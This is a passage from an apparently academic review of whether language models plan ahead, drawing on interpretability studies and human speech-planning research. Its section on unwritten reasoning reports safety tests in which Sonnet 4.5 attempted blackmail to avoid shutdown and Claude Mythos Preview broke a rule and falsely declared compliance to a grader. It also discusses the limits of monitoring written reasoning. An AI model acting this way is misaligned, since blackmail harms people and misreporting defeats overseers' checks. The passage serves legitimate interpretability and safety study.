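Information about final answers and story events is readable well in advance, but the successful interventions continued until the model wrote the answer or event. A fairer test would be to steer only at the last token before the reasoning or the next event, then let the model continue without interference. In the closest existing experiment, Hanna and Ameisen swapped activations just before a model introduced an animal into a story, which rarely changed the animal. That result doesn't rule out longer plans,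 but nobody has yet shown that a model follows one.

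## One planning mechanism or many separate ones?

The best causal evidence is for plans in which a rhyme shapes the end of a line, a noun determines the article before it, and a number determines a verb. A single general planner might produce all three by taking whatever goal the task supplies and finding words that lead up to it. Alternatively, a model might learn a separate routine for each task.

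Separate planning routines could still share parts. A feature for "accountant" is useful whenever accountants come up, and neurons that add numbers are useful for dates as well as sums. So finding that a model reuses its parts does not by itself show that it has a general planner.

### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

The clearest examples of interchangeable parts come from tasks that require no planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it could be working out the state first or recalling a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in the attribution graph:

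- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin".
- "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

The first two routes together make up the two-step path, and the third is a shortcut. The researchers found several parallel routes in this model for almost every prompt they examined.

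Researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. So the model works out the state and the kind of answer to give largely independently of each other.

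For the swap that produced "Sacramento", the researchers took the California features from a version of the prompt that had "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The shortcut from Dallas to Austin was still available during the swap, so the new features had to outweigh it. The step from a state to its capital also worked with other replacements, but the researchers had to inject the features more strongly when they stood for a place that was not a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

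Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for this kind of two-step reasoning looks similar in Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model, so it isn't unique to Claude.

### One addition circuit, many uses

Claude's addition circuit has parts that do different jobs at the same time. To add 36 and 59, it uses two main paths:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
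2. The other works out the last digit. A "6 plus 9" feature, which responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, activates features for sums ending in 5.

Together, the path that estimates the sum and the path that computes its last digit pick out 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the wrong last digit but is about the right size. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the inputs weakened the first path and did not affect the second. When asked how it adds, Claude instead describes the carrying method taught in schools.

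The "6 plus 9" feature is the most striking example of reuse in Claude. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

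To confirm that the model used the "6 plus 9" feature in the citation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed it, which changed the predicted year. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. The model used other features to represent when the journal was founded and to recognise that the year called for addition. The researchers don't know how it recognises this.

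A reusable part also has to work when its result isn't the final answer. Claude completes the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but features that respond to the type of expression counteract this and direct the 9 into the multiplication. The same addition features can therefore produce either an answer or an intermediate result, depending on the prompt. This account comes from a single graph, which the researchers say only suggests a general strategy.

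### Adding months with the same neurons

An open model provides stronger evidence of reuse. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it does not find the answer by moving six places around that circle.

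To show this, the researchers copied the part of the activations that carried the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, which should make the model answer "February" whatever the question. Similar transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, made the model write 14 and never the name of a month.

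The transfers also showed that the model's errors often arise in the part that converts the sum to a month. In 63% of transfers from questions it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the earlier part had computed the right sum, in this case 30.

Just 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, carry out the addition in all four tasks. They represent a sum $n$ as a position on several circles at once:

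$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100$$

Different groups of neurons handle different values of $T$. The sums 4, 14 and 24 share a position on the circle for $T = 10$, but the circle for $T = 20$ separates 14 from the other two. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues from this circuit that phrases such as "the addition circuit" conceal several parallel computations, each ambiguous by itself. So even a mechanism that serves many tasks may not be a single unit.

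### When a shared part does different work

The months experiment established reuse by moving a result from one task to another. Many studies instead identify the components that matter for each of two tasks and count the overlap. This is much weaker evidence of reuse, because two tasks may need the same component for different reasons.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and whole MLPs important for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Even unrelated tasks shared most of these components. With one of their two methods for finding the components, removing a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set.

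Individual neurons gave nearly the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but the neurons that mattered mostly changed from one example of a task to the next. Features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. Whether two tasks seem to share a mechanism therefore depends on the size of the parts researchers compare. The 28 addition neurons are an exception, since they serve several tasks and the transfers confirm that they perform the same function in each.

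An attention head's role can also change. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models a short list of facts about which points in a graph were connected and asked about one of the facts. Adding a fixed vector to the early activations made Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B read the second fact when the prompt asked for the first. The same heads then responded mostly to the second fact, and their effect on later heads changed.

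To measure how much one head's effect on another changes between tasks, the researchers predicted a later head's response from an earlier head's output. Using the relationship measured for the current task, rather than an average over both tasks, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The evidence for such a change is therefore much stronger in Gemma.

Attention heads sometimes keep their role across prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that when a model was prompted in two different ways to do the same task, on average 73% of the heads that represent the task were the same, and these shared heads produced the same output both times. The model often used different heads for unrelated tasks. A planner that worked for any task would need components that keep their role when the task changes.

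### Different heads for rhymes, answers and facts

In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 that carry a rhyme into the second line have little effect when the model answers a question. Maar and colleagues found that a head in layer 39 and the last few MLPs seem particularly important for question answering. They describe the two circuits as having a similar structure but different details. In both, the model stores information about the target at the end of the first line or the question, and attention heads and later MLPs use it to choose the next words.

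This is the most direct evidence for separate mechanisms, because it compares two planning tasks within one model. But the question-answering task only required the model to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun, while the rhyme had to influence words over a longer distance. That distance, or the difference between planning for a sound and planning for a meaning, may partly explain why the tasks used different heads.

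Jacopin compared rhyming with factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B. He looked for heads whose attention changed most when he steered the model towards another rhyme, and found five that recurred in at least two of his four prompts. None was among the ten most important heads for recalling facts. The rhyming heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the fact-recall heads were mostly in the late layers.

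This comparison says less about planning than it seems to:

- The model has 512 attention heads, so five chosen at random would miss a given set of ten about 90% of the time. The result gives no sign of shared heads, but it can't show that training has kept the two tasks apart.
- Each of the four rhyming prompts had a different main head. By the same standard, rhyming itself would count as several mechanisms. For one prompt, the main head was also the main head for factual recall.
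- Jacopin intervened at the last token of the prompt, where steering would affect an improvising model too.
- Recalling a fact is not planning, so a general planner would have no reason to use the same heads for it.

Hanna and Ameisen reach a similar conclusion from a different kind of evidence. They think models end up with "piecemeal planning abilities". The 14B Qwen-3 model, for example, reliably chose between "a" and "an" but hardly planned its rhymes.

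Uneven performance doesn't rule out a general planner, though, because a planner can fail when it lacks a target. The 8B model often seemed to lack one when it got "an" wrong. A better test is to supply the target. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for a noun in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put an article before it. A general planner should have prepared for the noun in those stories too, unless the boost was so strong that it made the models write the noun immediately.

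The circuits that worked share a common pattern: features for the planned word activate other features that promote words suited to come before it. This second group of features depends on the task. In the accountant sentence, it promotes "an", while in Claude's carrot couplet it promotes comparisons such as "like a".

### Two planning abilities in test results

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate planning abilities mainly by analysing which questions models get right. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about formal planning problems like the delivery robot problem, split evenly across eight tasks. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files.

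If planning were one ability, a model's results should depend only on how good it is at planning and how hard each question is. The researchers compared this with statistical models that have two or more abilities. In the version they prefer, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$ are the model's two abilities, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$ are the question's difficulty for each, and $\sigma$ converts each difference between ability and difficulty to a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

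Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning from structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers questions about single steps, such as whether a robot can pick up coffee where it is and what would change if it moved. Structural enumeration means surveying everything that could happen, for instance to decide whether the robot could ever reach a certain situation or what must happen on every route to the goal. Using larger models and having them reason in writing improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration.

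The case for exactly two abilities is weaker than the paper suggests. One of its criteria is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. The published values correspond to a sample size of nine, although tens of thousands of answers were graded. With a sample size of ten or more, the criterion would favour a single ability. Predictions of held-out answers are better evidence. Adding a second ability raised their accuracy from 84.7% to 86.1%, and a third and fourth added almost nothing.

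The researchers also showed Qwen3.5 models possible answers to the questions and trained a linear probe on the models' activations to predict whether each answer was valid. On average, the probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. The table gives results for four of the tasks.

| Task | Probe accuracy | Probe right but model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What follows from an action | 0.88 | 45.0% |
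| Whether a situation is reachable | 0.71 | 25.2% |
| What must happen on every route | about 0.58 | 30.2% |
| Whether an action can ever become possible | about 0.58 | 29.7% |

The first task depends mainly on operational reasoning and the other three on structural enumeration. Huang and colleagues suggest that models often represent the consequences of an action correctly but don't use this in their answers, and that they mostly cannot enumerate. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled answers and the models did not. The probe may have picked up patterns that distinguish valid answers even if the model had not worked anything out, and the researchers did not test this by changing the activations.

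They did test the second ability by giving a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters a complete list of reachable situations. Its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, while a misleading list lowered it. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program was wrong. This supports the view that the model can use such a list but struggles to make one. But the lists did not help with questions about what must happen on every route, where accuracy was 52.3% with them and 53.8% without. The second ability may therefore combine several skills.

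The two abilities are patterns in test scores, so they don't identify two mechanisms inside the models. One circuit could produce both patterns if some questions required it to run many more times than others. The questions are also about formal problems that models could reason about in writing, so the two abilities don't correspond to forward and backward planning of words.

### Reusable parts without a general planner

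The evidence for reusable parts is much stronger than the evidence for a general planner. The months experiment shows that a model can use one adding mechanism in several tasks, and the Dallas experiment shows that it can apply the same step to a different U.S. state. Planning also uses reusable parts. For example, the "green" feature that redirected Claude's couplet came from another poem and responds to the word in ordinary text.

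The robot's planner is general because it applies one procedure to any list of actions, so it could plan a train journey if given the right list. Language models seem to lack a shared procedure for getting from a target to the words before it, and seem to use separate connections for each task instead. One set leads from a noun to its article, and another leads from a rhyme to a phrase that can end with it.

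This conclusion could change, because most of the evidence for separate mechanisms comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which plan little beyond the next word or phrase. Claude 3.5 Haiku both wrote a line of verse towards the word "rabbit" and worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to a cosine problem, but nobody has reported whether the two tasks used any of the same components.

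Researchers could test for a shared procedure by moving a target between planning tasks, as Feucht and colleagues moved sums. Gemma-3-27B stores rhyme information at the newline of a couplet, so they could take its activations from the end of a question whose answer is "whale" and insert them there. If the model then wrote a line that led up to "whale", the part that prepares for a target would work with targets from either task. If it wrote an ordinary line and added "whale" at the end, the tasks would share only the representation of the word.

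## Can an unspoken plan be read out in words?

A probe can only detect what a researcher has trained it to detect, and an attribution graph can't be interpreted until someone labels its features. These limits make it hard to discover a plan that nobody suspected. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn activations directly into words, and its researchers used them on Claude models far more capable than the open models used in most planning research.

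### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ from the original model and writes a description $z$ of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error

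$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also checked whether the trained pairs had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the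 reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to carry information mostly through the ordinary meaning of their words.

### The carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers tried the method on the couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had seemed to plan "rabbit". For Claude Opus 4.6, the description of the newline after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and also mentioned "habit".

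To test whether this mattered to the output, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors. Then they steered Opus 4.6 in that direction, at the newline only and in a single layer:

$$\mathbf{h} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{h} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

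In one sample, "a starving rabbit" became "a ferocious mouse". Once the steering strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A more exact intervention, replacing the direction of the newline vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

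The steering result is evidence of forward planning, since a change at the newline affected a word several tokens later. It is weak evidence of backward planning, because "ferocious" leads up to "mouse" no better than "starving" does. It also does not show whether the newline vector held "rabbit" before steering, since a push towards "mouse" could change the ending even if the model had not yet chosen one. A stricter test would delete "rabbit" from the description without adding another animal, and check whether the model wrote "habit" instead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when researchers suppressed its "rabbit" features.

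The choice of poem is another weakness. Without steering, Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the same line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had published that line in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. A remembered ending could still be present at the newline, but it would reveal little about how the model composes new verse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have promoted that word. They avoided this problem in another experiment, where they gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for a random odd number, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited descriptions at one token of the system prompt so that even numbers were penalised, and steered at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often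 than it did after random steering. The edit changed only the model's apparent view of the reward, so promoting an inserted word can't easily explain the increase. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Which words is an activation likely to lead to?

The second method starts from cause and effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later on. Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This changes the final layer's vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of the final vector changes for a small change in each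 entry of the earlier one. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand short texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into scores for every token, as the model does after its last layer. Its output is a ranked list of tokens. $J_\ell$ is averaged across texts because, in any one text, a nudge might favour a word for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps the general tendency to say the word.

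The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. The "J-space" consists of the vectors that combine a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. At any given point, it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

A high rank still doesn't prove that the model is using a concept on a particular prompt. To test this, the researchers swap two concepts. They measure how strongly the activation points in each concept's direction, then exchange the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

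### Swapping a planned rhyme

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already listed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light".

"Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", so a change of rhyme sound can't explain the new ending. Most rhyme experiments on open models don't rule out that explanation. The word before the ending also changed to fit it, as backward planning requires.

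But the researchers made the swap at every token position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". A constant push towards "light" might favour "morning" by association, even in a model that had planned nothing. The experiment also doesn't show whether the plan was stored at the line break, and the published swap covers only one couplet. Repeating the experiment on many couplets, and making the swap only at the line break, would address all three problems.

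Gurnee and colleagues also looked for words that a model had chosen but been told to withhold. In seven prompts, a user asked the model to think of something from a category and not reveal it yet. The model's eventual answer was already at or near the top of the J-lens list while the model was processing the request. This was typically not true of the base version, which fits Maar and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models show stronger signs of planning.

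A similar test added an intervention, which the withheld-answer test lacked. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens listed "soccer" just before the model named it. After they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such replacements put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

### Reasoning steps that the model never writes

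Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer to "6".

The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions. The swap made the new answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the first swap worked because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

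They also tested whether intermediate concepts affect the answer more through the J-space than through the rest of the activation. They used other prompts to build a separate representation of each concept, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

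Longer calculations leave a series of intermediate results. When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any working, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. On the same sum in Sonnet 4.5, the researchers put 63 in place of different intermediate results:

| Number replaced with 63 | Remaining calculation | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
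| 21 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |

The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the model must have carried out the remaining steps on it. Only pushing the model towards saying "63" would not have produced different answers. However, the lens missed part of the calculation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space.

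A model can calculate while it writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

These experiments are good evidence that models reason silently in several steps, but the steps run forward from the given facts to the answer, so the reasoning is not backward chaining.

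### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space in terms of global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work largely in isolation, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The researchers argue that the J-space has a similar function because a model can report what is in it, change it on instruction and use it in different tasks.

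They tested the last of these properties by swapping "France" for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked but none of the number swaps did, so the evidence for a shared workspace is much better for some concepts than for others.

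The J-space also holds relatively little at once. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point. Many tasks also bypass it. In one test, a model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

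This selectivity limits what we can learn about planning from the lens. In another experiment, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them in roughly the right place, but the line length never appeared in the J-space, and swapping the numbers there did not move the break. Well-practised forms of planning, perhaps including the choice of "an" because "accountant" comes next, might be just as invisible to the lens.

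Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience, although *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, reports that headlines announced Anthropic had found consciousness. They also say the models do not reproduce the full architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information passes through the layers once instead of circulating in loops. It is also unclear whether concepts compete for entry as sharply as the theory proposes.

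In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see "several points of close similarity" between the J-space and the human workspace, but discuss the limits of the parallel and propose further tests. While writing their commentary, they exchanged questions with one of the researchers, and the team was still revising the study partly in response. The evidence about planning, including the result of swapping "fight" for "light", doesn't depend on whether the J-space resembles a brain.

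### How far can the descriptions be trusted?

Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce descriptions with made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the description of the carrot couplet includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, which further training did not reduce. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

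These checks only work for claims about the text. A false claim about what the model is planning is much harder to catch, because the text contains nothing to compare it with. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could infer more than the activation contains. If the newline vector in the carrot couplet encoded only a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the verbaliser might infer "rabbit" by itself. This is a real concern because the summaries it learned from early in training were guesses about what a model would need to predict the next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this possibility, which is one reason they test the verbaliser's descriptions by steering.

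The J-lens is less prone to this problem because it applies a fixed calculation and has no second model to fill in gaps. But its lists are much less expressive. They contain only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and they don't show how concepts are related. For example, in a couplet about a soldier, "fight" could be the planned ending or just the topic. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

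The choice of layer affects both methods, but it is a bigger problem for autoencoders because each one covers a single layer. In a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden motive, an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned the motive. One trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the motive. A plan could therefore be missing from a description only because the researchers looked at the wrong layer.

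Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with an autoencoder by giving an AI investigator claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four of the six, including the carrot couplet. The methods disagreed about a conversation in which an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, but the J-lens lists contained no sign of Russian that early. The scoring treated the autoencoder findings as correct, so agreement between the methods doesn't show that either was right.

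Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an online demonstration, now lets researchers outside Anthropic run their own tests on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. It includes an example about planning in poetry. Ma and Rui found that swapping activations at the newline changed the rhyme in a Gemma model of this size, but almost never in a Llama model of this size. If the coming rhyme appeared as often in descriptions of the Llama newline as in those of the Gemma newline, that would suggest the descriptions include words the model does not rely on at that position.

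### Why unwritten reasoning makes these readings more important

In December 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. This weakens the reassurance Xu, Jettkant and Ruis took from limits on how deeply models could search silently. The more a model can solve silently, the less a monitor can learn from its written reasoning about how it reached its answer.

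The J-lens may be most useful when a model writes out little of its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero at the heaviest setting. Its performance on school maths problems fell much more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing lets the model store in text what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. A model that writes less would then depend more on the part of its activations that the lens can read.

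Concepts that a model represents but doesn't write can change its behavior. In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Early in the prompt, the J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the change.

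The autoencoders' descriptions showed unwritten reasoning in a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a training task, the model was told not to use macros (a type of programming shortcut), but it used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, but its written output did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a model's view of its reward only in Opus 4.6, so the evidence about Mythos Preview's intentions comes from the descriptions alone.

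Readings at several tokens can also help distinguish planned deception from a discrepancy that the model detects late. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the autoencoder, the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this account. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had detected the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

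## How the models' planning compares with human reasoning

Researchers describe language models with words they normally use for people, such as "plan", "consider" and "work backwards". But a model can write a good couplet without composing it as a person would, so a fair comparison has to be between mechanisms. Simon and Newell applied this standard to their own programs in *Human Problem Solving* in 1970. Their Logic Theorist could prove theorems that people find difficult, but they held that such a program explains human thinking only to the extent that it finds solutions by the same processes people use.

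Psychologists can't replace a planned word inside someone's head, so they rely heavily on timing. If a later part of a sentence delays the first word, the speaker was probably planning that part before starting to speak.

### How far ahead people plan a sentence

According to the incremental theory of speech, people begin talking as soon as the first part of a sentence is ready and plan the rest as they go. In the theory's most radical version, a speaker needs to have planned only the first word and any short unstressed words attached to it before starting.

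Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, tested this theory with arithmetic. Students added two two-digit numbers and said the sum in one of three forms: by itself, at the start of a sentence ("Fifty is the answer") or at the end ("The answer is fifty"). Each of the 96 students used only one form. The researchers varied the difficulty of the tens and the ones separately, treating a column as easy if its digits added up to less than 5 and hard if they added up to more.

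The students didn't say "The answer is" immediately, although the words are the same for every problem and they could have worked out the sum while saying them. On problems without carrying, they waited an average of 2,281 milliseconds (ms) before speaking, about as long as students who said the sum first (2,307 ms) or said only the sum (2,299 ms). In all three forms, students started about 200 ms later when the tens were hard to add and about 270 ms later when the ones were hard to add.

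The students might have waited only because they had no reason to hurry. In a second experiment, 50 students had to begin "The answer is" before a bar on the screen finished shrinking, which took two to four seconds. The table compares the two experiments for the same sentence form and kind of problem, adding two two-digit numbers without carrying.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before speaking | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
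| Time spent saying "The answer is" | about 460 ms | 750 ms |
| Correct answers | 94% | 96% |
| What delayed the start | hard tens and hard ones | hard ones only |

Under a deadline, students did some of the arithmetic while talking, taking longer to say "The answer is" when either column was hard. Hard problems also delayed the start of speech by 26 ms, even though the sum came at the end of the sentence. Ferreira and Swets conclude that people can speak and plan at the same time, and that how much they plan in advance is a strategy they control rather than a fixed property of the speech system.

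The 26 ms delay is weak evidence that students had worked out the sum before they spoke, because someone who had only begun a harder addition might also start talking slightly later. The second experiment also left the problem on the screen and dropped the problems that required carrying, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

These experiments test only what is called forward planning in language models. The words "The answer is" stay the same whatever the sum, so the experiments can't show whether people choose earlier words to suit a later one. People clearly do this on a small scale, since they say "an" rather than "a" before "accountant".

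Other studies have found that speakers plan less far ahead. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) cite experiments in which speakers describing several objects planned as little as one object before they started speaking. *Rightward incrementality in encoding simple phrasal forms in speech production* reports seven experiments on Dutch verbs with particles, similar to "look up" in English. Speakers responded faster when all the possible answers shared their first part, but not when they shared only the second part. This suggests that people prepare the sounds of a short phrase from left to right.

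People may plan the meaning of a sentence further ahead than its sound. Ferreira and Swets describe a 1996 experiment by Meyer in which people heard a distracting word as they prepared a sentence with two nouns. A word related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence, but a word related in sound interfered only if it resembled the first noun.

In couplets, most open models seem to reverse the order people follow in ordinary conversation, using a rhyme sound from the first line without showing signs of having chosen a particular word. But a rhyme fixes the sound in advance, unlike conversation, and a human poet may also start from the sound. To compare models with people fairly, researchers would have to time people composing couplets.

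### How people work back from a goal

In means-ends analysis, the classic account of human problem solving, a person compares the present situation with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes the new goal. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, writes that means-ends analysis can be viewed as a general description of human cognition, although it needs additions to explain how people improve with practice.

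Some of the best-known evidence comes from physics. Simon and Simon (1978), in *Individual differences in solving physics problems*, asked one expert and one novice to think aloud as they solved simple problems about motion. Suppose a ball starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 5 seconds, and the question is how far it travels. According to Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a novice typically begins with an equation that contains the unknown:

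1. Distance is average speed times time, but the problem doesn't give the average speed.
2. The average speed is half the final speed, but the problem doesn't give the final speed.
3. The final speed is acceleration times time, and the problem gives both.

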